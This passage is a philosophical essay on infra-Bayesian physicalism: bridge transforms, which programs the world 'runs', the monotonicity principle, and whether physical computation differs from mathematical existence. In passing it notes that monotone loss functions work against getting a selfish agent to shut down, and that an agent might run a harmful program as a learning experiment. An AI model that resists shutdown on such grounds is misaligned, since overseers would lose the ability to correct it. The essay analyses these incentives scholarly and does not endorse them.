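The loss also depends on y, because α may leave some outputs open. For example, an agent may care whether a certain program finds a pair of twin primes above some enormous number, even if no machine will ever run the search. The theory permits this, although the agent's choice can't affect the answer. An agent whose loss depended only on y would have preferences like those of Dai's agent, which can care what happens in a program whether or not anything physical runs it.

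### The bridge transform

The agent's hypothesis is a belief about pairs (y, x), but its loss depends on pairs (y, α). The bridge transform adds the missing α. It maps a hypothesis Θ to Br(Θ), the set of all contributions θ on triples (y, α, x) that meet two conditions.

- **Membership:** every triple with positive weight has y in α.
- **Swapping:** for every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ(y′, x) = Σ θ(y, α, x), where the sum is over all y and α such that s(y) = y′ and y′ is in α, belongs to Θ.

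The membership condition requires the correct outputs to be among those compatible with the physical world. To apply the swapping condition, we choose a function s and replace each y with s(y), leaving α and x unchanged. We then delete the weight of any triple whose new outputs are not in α, and drop α from the rest. The result must be a contribution that the original hypothesis already allowed.

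The idea is that α can contain alternative outputs only if substituting them for the original ones doesn't conflict with the physical state. Kosoy and Appel describe this as the freedom to modify the computational universe as long as the facts "known by physics" stay the same. These are the facts about outputs that someone could infer from the physical state and the hypothesis.

The agent is considering a world that contains only a calculator, and is unsure whether 7 × 9 is 63 or 42. On one hypothesis, 7 × 9 has been entered and the calculator works, so the agent allows two combinations: the answer is 63 and the screen shows 63, or the answer is 42 and the screen shows 42. If the screen shows 63, α cannot contain both answers, because swapping 63 for 42 would give a world in which the answer is 42 but the screen shows 63, which the hypothesis excludes. So α can contain only 63, and the world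 runs the multiplication.

Under another hypothesis, the calculator is switched off and the screen is blank whatever 7 × 9 equals. The hypothesis still allows the combination we get by swapping one answer for the other, so α can contain both answers, and the world need not run the multiplication. Swapping answers can test whether the world runs the multiplication only if the hypothesis leaves the answer open, so the agent needs Knightian uncertainty about what programs return.

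### A program with one bit of output

The physical world may depend only loosely on a program's output. Suppose a program returns 0 or 1, and the only physical fact is whether a lamp is on. The lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if the output is 1. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output.

Total variation distance, the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 is the overlap.

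| | Lamp on | Lamp off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the output is 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Probability if the output is 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Overlap (the smaller of the two) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Remainder if the output is 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Remainder if the output is 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

These numbers could come from a lamp that works in one of two ways. With probability 0.3, it comes on two times in three, regardless of the program. With probability 0.7, it comes on if the program's output is 0 and stays off if the output is 1. In the first case, nothing physical depends on the program, so the world need not run it. In the second, the output can be read from the lamp, so the world does run it.

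Kosoy and Appel prove in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* that the bridge transform gives the same answer. The greatest probability it allows for the program being unrun is 1 minus the total variation distance, and in this example that probability is 0.3. To see why, let u be the weight on triples in which the lamp is on and α contains both outputs. The swapping condition allows us to change every output to 1, and no weight is lost because 1 is in α in all of these triples. The combination of output 1 with the lamp on then has weight at least u. The hypothesis allows that combination a weight of at most 0.2, so u is at most 0.2. For triples in which the lamp is off, changing every output to 0 gives a limit of 0.1 by the same reasoning. The total is therefore at most 0.3.

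The limit can also be reached. Suppose the output is 0, and the weights are 0.7 for the lamp being on with α = {0}, 0.2 for the lamp being on with α = {0, 1}, and 0.1 for the lamp being off with α = {0, 1}. If we change every output to 1, the weight of 0.7 disappears, because 1 is not in {0}. This leaves 0.2 with the lamp on and 0.1 with it off, where the hypothesis allows up to 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. The remaining weights total only 0.3, which is why the theory needs contributions whose weights add up to less than 1.

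If the two distributions were identical, the probability that the program isn't run could be as high as 1, and if they didn't overlap at all, the world would certainly run it. This probability is only an upper limit. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to a simple quantum agent, notes that the greatest probability of a program being run is always 1, so only the probability of it not being run is informative.

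The figure of 0.3 depends on how much of the world the hypothesis describes, because a more detailed description may show that a program is running. Suppose the lamp is unreliable because of a loose wire, but the chip that controls it stores the output correctly. If Φ includes the state of the chip, the two distributions no longer overlap, and the program is certainly run.

An agent with several hypotheses can also miss that a program is run if it averages them before applying the bridge transform. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to a hypothesis on which the lamp is on exactly when the program's output is 1, and 1/2 to another on which the lamp is on exactly when the output is 0. On either hypothesis, the world certainly runs the program. But if the agent averages them first, the lamp is on with probability 1/2 whatever the output is, and the transform then allows a probability of 1 that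 the program isn't run. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis separately, drop the physical state, and then average the results by the probabilities of the hypotheses. This order also works for hypotheses that describe the physical world in different terms, since the results all concern the same pairs (y, α).

### Which memories are real

The agent's own program, G, takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. The agent finds itself in the world by applying the same test to G as to any other program. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that will raise its left or right hand on seeing a red room. If, under a hypothesis, the physical world would differ depending on which hand G selects on that input, then the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

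A policy, π, specifies an action for each possible history. To evaluate it, the agent keeps only the pairs (y, α) that are consistent with its following π. The simplest rule would require G to return π's action on every history, including those that never took place. Somebody might run G on such a history, for example by giving an agent invented memories of the previous day. If the agent had to treat its choice as settling what happens in those runs too, it couldn't rely on its memories or learn from experience.

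Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the requirement only to real histories. A remembered history is real if the world has run G on each earlier part of it and G returned the actions that the history records. For example, the history "saw a red room, raised the left hand, saw a green room" is real only if G returns "left hand" on seeing a red room in every computational universe in α. If the world never ran G on the red room, or if G would have raised the right hand, the history is fake. The agent then treats whatever G does next on that history as a fact about its surroundings that it doesn't control. Kosoy and Appel add a similar condition for any computer the agent uses, so that the agent is treated as controlling its choices only where the computer has reported outputs correctly.

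Kosoy explained to Filan that the relevant continuity is logical, not physical, so an agent's history doesn't become fake if the agent sleeps, then wakes up and continues from the same sequence of observations and actions. The definition doesn't mention time or place, so waking up on another machine would make no difference either.

Let C(π) be the set of pairs (y, α) consistent with following π on every real history. The loss of the policy is

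L(π) = max over θ of Σ θ(y, α) · L(y, α),

where θ ranges over the contributions in the agent's transformed belief that give weight only to pairs in C(π). The agent picks a policy for which this worst case is as small as possible.

Kosoy and Appel call their definition of a real history tentative, and they have some reason to be cautious. The definition is mainly meant to let agents learn, but Kosoy told Filan that they had not yet proved any limit on how much an agent loses while learning. The choice of rule doesn't always matter much. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the simpler rule and reports that its theorems hold under both rules, although the expected losses can differ.

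### The button again

For the button, let R contain three programs: the agent's own program (with a description of the button as its input), GOOD, and BAD. The agent's program returns either "press" or "leave". The agent hasn't worked out the details of the simulated lives, but to keep the example small, suppose it considers only two possible records for each program, g₁ and g₂ for GOOD and b₁ and b₂ for BAD. Γ then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 elements. The agent's hypothesis is that if its program returns "press", the button goes down and the computer's memory ends up containing the record of GOOD, and that if its program returns "leave", the button stays up and the memory ends up containing the record of BAD.

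Suppose the correct records are g₁ and b₁. For each act, the table gives the largest α that meets both conditions of the bridge transform.

| The agent's program returns | Physical state | Largest α | Programs the world must run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Button down, g₁ in memory | (press, g₁, b₁) and (press, g₁, b₂) | The agent's program and GOOD |
| Leave | Button up, b₁ in memory | (leave, g₁, b₁) and (leave, g₂, b₁) | The agent's program and BAD |

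In both rows GOOD has the record g₁ and BAD has the record b₁. Both programs exist and have the same outputs whatever the agent does. But if the agent presses the button, the state of the memory rules out g₂ and does not determine the record of BAD. If the agent doesn't press the button, the memory rules out b₂ and does not determine the record of GOOD. Pressing the button changes α, and the agent's loss function can respond to the change.

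Suppose the agent's loss is 0 if the world runs GOOD and 20 if it doesn't. If the agent presses the button, the memory contains the record of GOOD, so every α that the transform allows settles that record, and the worst-case loss is 0. If the agent doesn't press it, the transform allows an α that leaves the record open, and the worst-case loss is 20, so the agent presses. It would still press if it were also certain that every mathematical object exists, because Γ already gives every program an output.

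The original transform never rules out that a program is running, so it is harder for the agent to act on a wish that the world not run BAD. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* tries to remove this restriction.

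## When does the physicalist formalism itself say that everything is run?

The agent in the last example pressed the button because pressing changed which programs the world runs. But the example assumed that the agent had not worked out what happens in GOOD and BAD. If the agent knows both simulated lives in full, infra-Bayesian physicalism implies that the world runs both programs whatever the agent does, so it again has no reason to press.

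### Knowing the answers in advance

Suppose the agent's hypothesis allows only the record g₁ for GOOD and only b₁ for BAD. Two computational universes remain, (press, g₁, b₁) and (leave, g₁, b₁). If the agent presses, the lowered button rules out "leave", so α contains only (press, g₁, b₁). If it doesn't press, α contains only (leave, g₁, b₁). Either way, GOOD and BAD each have a single output throughout α, so the world runs both. If the agent's loss is 20 when the world doesn't run GOOD, the agent expects a loss of 0 from either act.

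If the hypothesis allows only one computational universe, y₀, then α = {y₀} and the world runs every program in R. This holds whatever the physics, even if Φ consists of a single featureless state. The result is a special case of Proposition 2.7 in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which limits α to computational universes that the hypothesis allows together with the actual physical state. The proposition follows from the swapping condition. If α contains y′, we can replace the correct outputs with y′ and no weight disappears, so the hypothesis must already allow y′ with that physical state.

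Only one computational universe is mathematically possible, so an agent that knew every output would have to conclude that the world runs everything. The Platonist needs the premise that physical processes run every computation whatever anyone does. Platonism alone could not establish that premise, but this conclusion seems to.

Ordinary probabilities don't avoid the problem. Suppose a program returns 0 or 1, the agent gives each output a probability of 1/2, and the only physical fact is a screen that stays blank either way. Nothing physical depends on the program, so we would expect α to contain both outputs. But if α = {0, 1} has all the weight, changing every 0 to 1 gives output 1 a weight of 1, and its limit under the hypothesis is 1/2, so the swapping condition excludes this case. The same applies to any single distribution, because moving weight from one output to another pushes the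 second above its limit. So whenever the weights add up to 1, α contains only the correct outputs, and the world runs everything.

The transform does allow contributions in which the program is not run, but they have a smaller total, up to 1/2 in this example. This is presumably why Kosoy says only that, with ordinary probabilities, "more or less" all programs are always running.

A single distribution also distorts the agent's comparison of its own acts, because the agent evaluates each act using only the contributions consistent with that act. If the agent is certain that it will press, the only contribution left for "leave" gives everything a weight of zero, so the expected loss of leaving is 0, the best possible score. Kosoy calls this result Nirvana. Suppose pressing would lead to a loss of 1 and leaving to a loss of 20. An agent that is certain it will press scores pressing at 1 and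 leaving at 0, so it prefers to leave. If it instead gives pressing a probability of 0.99 and leaving 0.01, pressing scores 0.99 and leaving scores 0.2. It still prefers to leave, because the less likely the agent thinks an act is, the smaller the expected loss it assigns to that act.

### Why the agent has to be uncertain

Knightian uncertainty solves both problems. If the agent's hypothesis contains every distribution over the two outputs, it includes one that makes output 1 certain. Changing every 0 to 1 gives a result the hypothesis allows. So α = {0, 1} can have all the weight, and the world doesn't have to run the program. The agent also keeps contributions of full weight for both of its acts, so it scores pressing at 1 and leaving at 20, as it should.

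The uncertainty can also be partial. Suppose the hypothesis contains only distributions that give output 1 a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and the screen is still blank. Let u be the weight on α = {0, 1}, and let a and b be the weights on α = {0} and α = {1}. Changing every output to 0 shows that a + u is at most 0.8, and changing every output to 1 shows that b + u is at most 0.5. If the weights add up to 1, then u is at most 0.3. This bound is the width of the probability range, so it falls to zero as the range narrows to a single probability.

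Without such uncertainty, the question has a trivial answer. Kosoy says, roughly, that the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes.

Whether a computer is running BAD should depend on the computer, not on how much somebody knows about BAD. Kosoy and Appel raise this worry when they ask whether it is an objective matter which facts about programs are manifest. They answer that the knower is part of the world too. Once an agent has learned a program's output, the agent's state reflects that output, so the world does depend on it. A second agent that knows the first to be a rational physicalist should agree. Kosoy and Appel offer this as a possible line of research, but they have no theorem showing that physicalist agents would agree in general.

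The answer is convincing when the agent learned the record of BAD by working it out, because working out a complete record of a life means going through its steps. But it has the strange consequence that an agent that has worked out BAD once has no reason, as far as BAD is concerned, to stop another computer from running it again, because α records whether the world runs a program and not how often.

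The answer is less convincing for an agent that is certain without having calculated anything. A programmer could write into the agent's hypothesis that GOOD has the record g₁. If that is false, the agent will treat a mistake as a fact that the physical world has settled.

The Platonist is right that only one computational universe is correct, but no agent inside the world can know enough to rule out all the others, so certainty about all of mathematics is not a realistic threat. A smaller problem remains, and it grows with the agent's knowledge. Kosoy and Appel note that reducing uncertainty about mathematics or physics means that the world runs more computations, which lowers the agent's loss.

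### Programs that might be running unseen

The loss always goes down, which is odd because there are some programs we would rather the world did not run. This happens because of a property of the transform that holds even for an agent with a lot of Knightian uncertainty.

According to Proposition 2.4, if the transform allows a contribution, it also allows every contribution we can get from it by shrinking the sets α, as long as each α still contains the correct outputs. This holds because, when we swap outputs, we delete the triples whose new outputs are not in α. If α is smaller, we delete more, so the result has no more weight anywhere than before. A hypothesis that allows a contribution allows any smaller one, so the condition still holds.

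For the switched-off calculator, α can therefore contain either both 63 and 42 or only 63. The agent can conclude that the world need not run 7 × 9, but never that the world does not run it.

Kosoy and Appel wanted this because a more detailed description of the world can always reveal new runs, as it did with the chip behind the unreliable lamp. If the agent had already ruled those runs out, discovering them would contradict its earlier beliefs instead of narrowing them down.

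### Preventing BAD

The possibility of unseen runs alone is no reason to stop caring about the visible ones. Suppose an agent loses 10 if BAD runs anywhere, and assigns probability 1/2 to a hidden run that it can't affect. Preventing the visible run lowers its expected loss from 10 to 5. But a physicalist agent uses the worst case, in which there is a hidden run, so preventing the visible one doesn't reduce its loss.

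Proposition 3.1 makes this precise. For any loss function L, define

L_max(y, α) = max of L(y, α′) over all α′ ⊆ α that contain y.

L_max is the greatest loss the agent could suffer if the world ran at least as much as α implies. By the proposition, L and L_max have the same worst-case expectation under any belief that is closed under shrinking α. The original transform produces only such beliefs, so it makes no difference whether the agent starts with L or L_max.

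Kosoy and Appel don't apply the proposition to a choice like the button, but the calculation is easy. Suppose the agent is again uncertain about the records of GOOD and BAD, and loses 10 if the world runs BAD and nothing otherwise. If it presses, the largest possible α leaves the record of BAD open, but a smaller α settles that record and has a loss of 10, so L_max is 10. If it doesn't press, L_max is also 10, since the computer then visibly runs BAD. The agent is therefore indifferent, and it would not press if pressing added even a small loss.

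Suppose instead that the agent loses 10 if the world fails to run GOOD. The agent then presses, because pressing reduces its worst-case loss from 10 to 0. If it presses, the memory contains GOOD's record, so every possible α settles that record. If it doesn't press, some α leaves the record open.

An agent using the original transform can therefore have a reason to create a happy life but never a reason to prevent a miserable one as such. The argument against optimizing succeeds for prevention, even without assuming Platonism or Tegmark's view, because the agent cannot rule out a hidden run and judges its acts by the worst case.

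### The monotonicity principle

Only L_max affects what the agent does, so Kosoy and Appel propose requiring from the start that a loss function never decrease when α grows. This requirement, called the monotonicity principle, roughly means that running more computations can never make things worse.

Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, being in a red room or being in a green one. Leaving aside cases where the two programs depend on each other, the world can run neither experience, one of them, or both. The principle requires that running neither be at least as bad as running either one alone, and that running either one alone be at least as bad as running both. Suppose the agent likes green rooms and hates red ones, with the losses in the middle column below. The last column gives L_max, the loss that would actually guide its choices.

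| Experiences the world runs | Intended loss | Loss that guides the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Red only | 10 | 10 |
| Green only | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The agent still prefers a green room to a red one. But it no longer minds if someone adds a red room to a world that already has a green one, and it would not give up anything to replace a life in a red room with no life at all.

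The principle makes the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, at least if we hold the outputs of programs fixed. Adding a world that is causally disconnected from this one can never be bad on balance, however miserable its inhabitants are. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome, and having extra copies of itself is never bad.

Kosoy and Appel construct a loss function for selfish agents that takes each history a copy of the agent experiences and finds the worst way it could have continued. The agent's loss is the lowest of these worst-case losses. Suppose two copies live full lives with losses of 2 and 9. The agent's loss is 2, and torturing the second copy would not change it. If the only copy dies after a day, the agent's loss is what it would have been had the remaining days gone as badly as they could. Kosoy and Appel say that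 this construction is somewhat arbitrary but the principle behind it is not. They add that it counts against getting a selfish agent to shut down.

Most people can imagine lives, and perhaps whole worlds, that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest four ways of dealing with the conflict, roughly in order of plausibility. They find it most plausible that a perfect physicalist must obey the principle but human beings are not perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make us perfect physicalists, and it took people centuries to stop treating the human mind as metaphysically special. This may be true, but then the theory doesn't describe human values, and people who want to prevent BAD will need another account of why they should.

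Kosoy later sketched such an account for an AI that treats its user as a privileged observer. Each hypothesis includes a translation from physical states into the user's actions and observations, and the AI's loss can depend on those actions and observations without obeying the monotonicity principle. This translation is a bridge rule, so the approach brings back part of what the theory was designed to remove.

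Kosoy and Appel next suggest that something is wrong with the formalism. They mention an easy repair, which they expect to have drawbacks of its own.

Kosoy and Appel also suggest that people who seem to prefer death to a terrible life may not fully believe that death is final. An agent has never died before, so it can't be sure what follows. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it will rank death above the very worst outcome. This could explain some attitudes to one's own death, and they think similar reasoning covers agents that care about others. But it doesn't seem to explain why someone would object to creating a separate world full of misery, because that objection concerns what happens to people while they are alive.

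Their last suggestion is to accept the consequences. One reader of the theory found this fairly attractive and offered an evolutionary explanation of why we resist it. Our ancestors had to avoid certain injuries in almost all circumstances, so evolution gave us an aversion to suffering so strong that it sometimes makes us prefer not to exist, though it didn't evolve to do that. This might explain where the preference comes from, but it doesn't show that it is mistaken. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it.

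The practical damage may be smaller than these consequences suggest. Kosoy and Appel consider an AI that learns its user's loss function and then acts on the monotone version, and they expect the results to be close to what the user wants in all probable scenarios. The AI would choose wrongly if its only options were the destruction of everything and something even worse, but by then something would already have gone badly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, although it would usually have no incentive to do so. An exception is an AI that builds a separate world for each of several users, since one user's world might contain things that another considers atrocities. Kosoy and Appel admit that they may have overlooked other failures. Their estimate also concerns how often the error would matter, and an agent that sees no reason to stop BAD is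 still wrong about BAD even if it rarely gets the chance to act on the mistake.

### The conservative bridge transform

The simple repair became the basis of a revised theory, which Ogren set out in April 2025 in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, crediting the mathematics to Kosoy. The theory keeps the original transform, now called liberal, as a first step and builds a conservative bridge transform from it as follows.

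1. Apply the liberal transform and keep only the maximal contributions, those in which we cannot move any weight to a larger α or add any weight without breaking the transform's conditions.
2. For each maximal contribution and each function s from Γ to Γ, replace y with s(y), delete any triple whose new outputs are not in α, and include the result.
3. Include all mixtures of these contributions, all limits of such mixtures, and every contribution that gives no triple more weight than one of them does.

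The last step can reduce weights, but it never shrinks α, so it doesn't reintroduce the possibility that the world runs everything. In Kosoy's interpretation, a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

In the button example, only the largest α for each act now matters. If the agent presses, that α leaves the record of BAD open, so the agent can conclude that the world doesn't run BAD. The table compares the worst-case losses under the two transforms.

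| The agent loses 10 if | Liberal, press | Liberal, leave | Conservative, press | Conservative, leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world does not run GOOD | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The world runs BAD | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent now has as much reason to prevent BAD as to create GOOD. In the lamp example, the conservative transform keeps the limit of 0.3 on the probability that the program is not run and adds a limit of 0.7 on the probability that it is run.

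Selfish agents also benefit, because an agent with several copies no longer has to use the loss of its best-off copy. It could use the average or worst loss across its copies, or give some weight to each.

The revised theory also applies the membership and swapping conditions directly to beliefs about pairs (y, α), without mentioning physical states. So an agent can't be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 while believing that nothing in the world has computed it. Every belief that meets these conditions is the conservative transform of some hypothesis about physics, including beliefs that particular programs don't run.

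One theorem about these beliefs is that if the world runs one program exactly when a second program returns a certain output, the world must run at least part of the second program, and all of it if the second program has only two possible outputs. The agent's program has only two possible outputs, "press" and "leave", and the world runs GOOD only if it returns "press". So if the button works as described, the world must run the agent's own program, and it isn't enough for the agent's decision to exist as mathematics.

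### What the repair costs

Ogren uses a very small example to show that the conservative transform lacks a property that the liberal one has. Let there be two computational universes, Γ = {1, 2}, and one physical state. An agent that knows nothing allows every contribution. The conservative transform then gives it α = {1, 2} and nothing smaller, so it is confident that computations have no connection with physics and that the world runs nothing. If it then learns that the correct computational universe is 1, the transform gives it α = {1}, so it is confident that the world runs everything.

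Learning normally removes possibilities, but here the agent has moved to one it had excluded. Under the liberal transform, α = {1} was a possibility from the beginning, so the same discovery only removes others.

This matters because the worst case was attractive as a guaranteed upper limit on loss. Suppose the agent loses 10 whenever the world runs a certain program, and the two computational universes differ over that program's output. The agent's worst-case loss is 0 before learning and 10 afterwards, although what it learned was true and its earlier hypothesis had allowed for it, so the earlier figure was not a safe upper limit. The example also shows that the conservative transform does not remove the effect of certainty, since the world still runs everything when only one computational universe is allowed. An agent that uses the transform therefore needs Knightian uncertainty just as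 much as one that doesn't.

More detailed physics causes the same difficulty. An agent that sees only the calculator's blank screen will conclude that the world doesn't run 7 × 9, and will have to reverse that conclusion if it opens the calculator and finds a chip that has been computing the answer all along. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel expected that keeping only the maximal contributions would somehow harm an agent's ability to learn, because it is incompatible with both kinds of refinement. Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle expresses something true about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't learn with confidence that one isn't, and this limits what anyone could prove about the agent's performance.

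That limit seems tolerable. A person can be certain that there is a mouse in the house, but hardly that there is none, and most people sensibly assume there is none until they have reason to think otherwise. The conservative transform builds in the same kind of assumption about programs. This would be more reassuring if someone had shown how much an agent can lose by making that assumption.

Nobody had shown this when Ogren wrote. Ogren calls the missing connection with learning theory the biggest hole in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Filling it would require a definition of regret, the amount by which an agent does worse than it could have done, and a proof that regret stays small. Ogren also notes that nobody has found a list of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies, so a better transform may replace the conservative version.

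An agent that cares what the world runs has a problem with learning, because working out what a program does may mean running it. It could use rough methods to narrow down what happens in BAD and stop before it had the full record. But if it is too afraid of running the wrong thing, it may not learn enough. Ogren suggests that it may have to be unconcerned about programs it runs on a single trusted computer.

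Kosoy has outlined a definition of learning that makes a similar exception. In general, an agent can't learn about the physical world by trying everything, because some mistakes are irreversible. But with enough computing power, it can learn the outputs of programs by running them. In the outline, one part of the agent runs computational experiments, a second learns from them and writes a program, and a third uses that program to act in the world. The standard for judging the learner ignores the side effects of the experiments, including any loss from running those programs, because counting them would usually rule out the unlimited experimentation that learning requires. An agent could therefore meet this standard while running BAD as an experiment, even if its loss function counts every world that runs BAD as worse.

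## Is being physically run different from merely existing?

If an agent cares which programs the world runs, it can have a reason to press the button even though every program exists as mathematics. But the agent also holds that it doesn't matter which material runs a computation, so it may seem odd for it to insist that some material must. If its only reason is that it would otherwise have nothing to optimize, the requirement looks like an excuse. A better reason would explain what the people in GOOD and BAD would lack if those programs were never run.

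### The memory stick

Tegmark doubts that running a simulation adds anything to the universe it simulates. On his hypothesis, every simulated universe already exists as a mathematical structure, so he asks whether it exists in some sense "more" when someone runs it. He then considers a computer that does less and less.

Like the Copy in *Permutation City*, people in a simulation can't tell how fast the computer is running. If we treat a universe as a four-dimensional spacetime that contains its whole history, a computer could store that history without computing it step by step, and Tegmark thinks the inhabitants should feel just as real. He also thinks the format of the data doesn't matter to them, so the computer could compress it to the laws and the initial state, which determine the rest. For our universe both may be quite short, and the complete description would probably fit on a memory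 stick, with no need for a processor. Tegmark finds it absurd that the stick's existence could affect whether the universe it describes is real.

Someone who thinks that running matters can agree about the stick, because a stick that holds only some laws and an initial state isn't running anything. In the Fractran example, the fraction 3/2 and the number 36 determine the result 81, but 81 doesn't appear on the page until someone multiplies. The argument therefore depends on its two middle steps, each of which removes something. The first replaces a running computer, where each state produces the next, with a stored history, where changing one state would leave the others as they were. The second compresses that history, which removes nearly all of the states. The fact that the inhabitants of a slow simulation don't notice its slowness doesn't show that a simulation that does no computation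 has inhabitants.

### Does a simulator create anything?

A mathematician on a discussion forum defends a similar conclusion. If there were two copies of our universe, nobody in either could tell that there was more than one. The same is true of any number N of copies or simulations. The mathematician then sets N to zero and concludes that we can drop the idea that a universe has to be physically realized.

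The last step, from one copy to none, differs from the earlier ones. People in a universe can't tell how many copies of it are running, but they may need at least one in order to exist. They could fail to notice that there were none only if they existed anyway, which is what the argument is supposed to show.

The post also appeals to simplicity, since stating the equations of physics takes fewer words than stating that matter exists and obeys them. But an equation alone is not a theory of what exists. To make it one, we have to add either that something obeys the equation or that its solutions exist and contain people with experiences. The second addition is not obviously shorter than the first.

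The post's most interesting argument is that a simulation depends on the universe it simulates, although we tend to think the simulation brings that universe into being. Suppose a computer in universe A simulates universe B. B's laws determine what happens in B, and the computer displays a certain result because B's laws have that result. If a cosmic ray flips a bit, the computer is then simulating a different universe, B′, whose laws include an exception at that moment and which also exists as mathematics. A commenter asked whether there is then a universe like ours in which every newly formed planet turns into a kangaroo and suffocates. The author accepted that there is, and that it existed before anyone thought of it.

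Another commenter compares simulating a person to calculating pi. A program that calculates digits of pi for the first time doesn't seem to create them. A program that simulates a person does the same kind of symbol manipulation, so it seems we should say that it doesn't create the person's thoughts either.

The post is right that nobody can change BAD's record by running BAD, and that the computer's memory ends up as it does because of what BAD returns. But Kosoy and Appel define running by this same dependence of the physical world on a program's output. Preventing the run doesn't change BAD, but it ensures that nothing in the agent's world depends on BAD. The fact that the memory depends on BAD, and not the reverse, doesn't settle whether anyone is miserable when nothing depends on BAD. A digit of pi has a value even if nothing ever calculates it, so we readily separate what the digit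 is from whether anything calculates it.

### Irrelevant material and absent material

We saw earlier that you can pay a debt in coins or notes but not with nothing, so some material can be necessary even if the kind of material is irrelevant. A comment on *The conscious tape* can be used to strengthen the charge of inconsistency. The commenter argues that a computational analysis gives the same result if we transfer the algorithm and its machine to the tape of a Turing machine, and that an analysis that gives a different result isn't computational. To study the actual process, we would have to look at something like how many bits it erases, and the commenter finds it hard to believe that consciousness is a pattern of waste heat. A computationalist who insists that the computation must be run therefore seems to be relying on something other than computation.

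This charge depends on what "computation" means. *Eight questions for computationalists* asks people who think consciousness is just computation whether they mean something an abstract machine does, as in theorems about Turing machines, or something a concrete machine does, as when a calculator adds 2 and 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* draws the same distinction, and notes that the mathematical theory can be developed largely without considering physical implementation. In the concrete sense, whether a computation takes place is itself a fact about computation.

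An agent that cares only whether some physical process runs BAD treats chips and neurons alike, and it doesn't need to know how hot or fast they are. Its values are consistent, but consistency alone doesn't show that it matters whether a physical process runs BAD.

Recent philosophical work on machine consciousness mostly uses the concrete sense. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) defines computational functionalism in terms of abstract causal roles "in a system that performs information processing". On this definition, silicon can have mental states if its computation and organization are right, but some system has to do the processing. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) adds that the organization must belong to the system itself, regardless of how an observer labels its parts. This condition is needed because, as Mallah points out in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation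 of Computations*, virtually any system implements any computation unless we restrict how we match physical states to computational ones.

These definitions were written to say what computationalism about minds means, which suggests that the requirement wasn't invented to rescue optimization. But a definition can't show that a computation without a system would lack experience. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes a more direct challenge from Lerchner, who uses the term "abstraction fallacy" for treating abstract computational descriptions as if they were intrinsic physical processes. If suffering is a physical process, someone who infers from the mathematics of BAD that a person is suffering would commit this fallacy. Tegmark would answer that a physical process is itself a mathematical structure.

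The same paper describes a view on which computation is a property of physical mechanisms and cannot be freely moved from one medium to another. This view supports the requirement that a computation be physically run to matter. But a computationalist should hesitate to adopt it, because portability made it plausible that a mind in a computer matters as much as one in a brain.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) reports Levin's "radical Platonist view" that patterns of thought and bodily form exist in a non-physical space and that physical systems act as interfaces to them. Even if this is true, a body or machine still matters because it gives a pattern access to the physical world. A pattern without an interface might exist but feel nothing.

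### What a run might add

One answer is that a physical run takes place in time and has effects. A pain does too, since it begins at a certain time, gets better or worse, and makes a person wince. Abstract objects, as Platonists define them, don't exist in time and have no effects. In the sequence 36, 54, 81, the second number comes after the first only in the way that B comes after A in the alphabet. If a pain has to occur at a time and affect what follows, no sequence of numbers is a pain.

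Tegmark can reply that spacetime as a whole doesn't change either, and we still have experiences in it. So the timelessness of mathematical structures isn't enough to show that being physically run matters. Someone who holds that view also has to say that events in our history cause one another, while the numbers in a sequence only follow by a rule. This is a real difference if causes produce their effects. But if causation is only a regular correlation between states, as dust theory has it, then the numbers cause one another too, because 54 follows 36 every time.

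Kosoy and Appel's definition of running avoids this dispute about causation because it requires only dependence. Suppose an agent doesn't know BAD's record and considers five physical worlds.

| What the world contains | Are BAD's states there? | Does the world depend on BAD's record? | Must the world run BAD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer that works through BAD | Yes, one after another | Yes | Yes |
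| A disk with a faithful copy of that computer's results | Yes, side by side | Yes | Yes, because of the earlier run |
| A disk that chance has filled with BAD's record | Yes, side by side | No | No |
| A memory stick with BAD's instructions and initial state | Only the first | No | No |
| Nothing that corresponds to BAD | No | No | No |

The chance disk would have contained the same marks even if BAD had returned a different record, so the agent can swap one record for another without contradicting any physical fact. The same is true of the stick, which contains only the instructions and the initial state. So the agent has a reason to reject the stick that doesn't depend on how fast or in what order a computer works.

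Critics of computationalism have attacked the distinction between a computation and a recording. They describe a cellular automaton that emulates a human brain, in which they can blur this distinction as much as they like without changing the physical implementation, and conclude that a purely computational account of consciousness is unsatisfactory. Their objection concerns whether a system could have responded to other inputs. But Kosoy and Appel's test includes the input in the computation and varies only what the program returns, so a machine that handles a single input can pass it. A faithful recording also passes if and only if the original run does, so the test doesn't need a sharp boundary between them.

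But it is less clear why dependence should matter to the person in BAD. If someone could obtain the complete record by a shortcut, without going through the steps of the life, the world would depend on the record even though perhaps nobody had lived the life. There may be no such shortcut for a whole life. If so, dependence is a reliable sign that the steps have taken place, but we have reason to care about the steps rather than the dependence.

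### A computer in another structure

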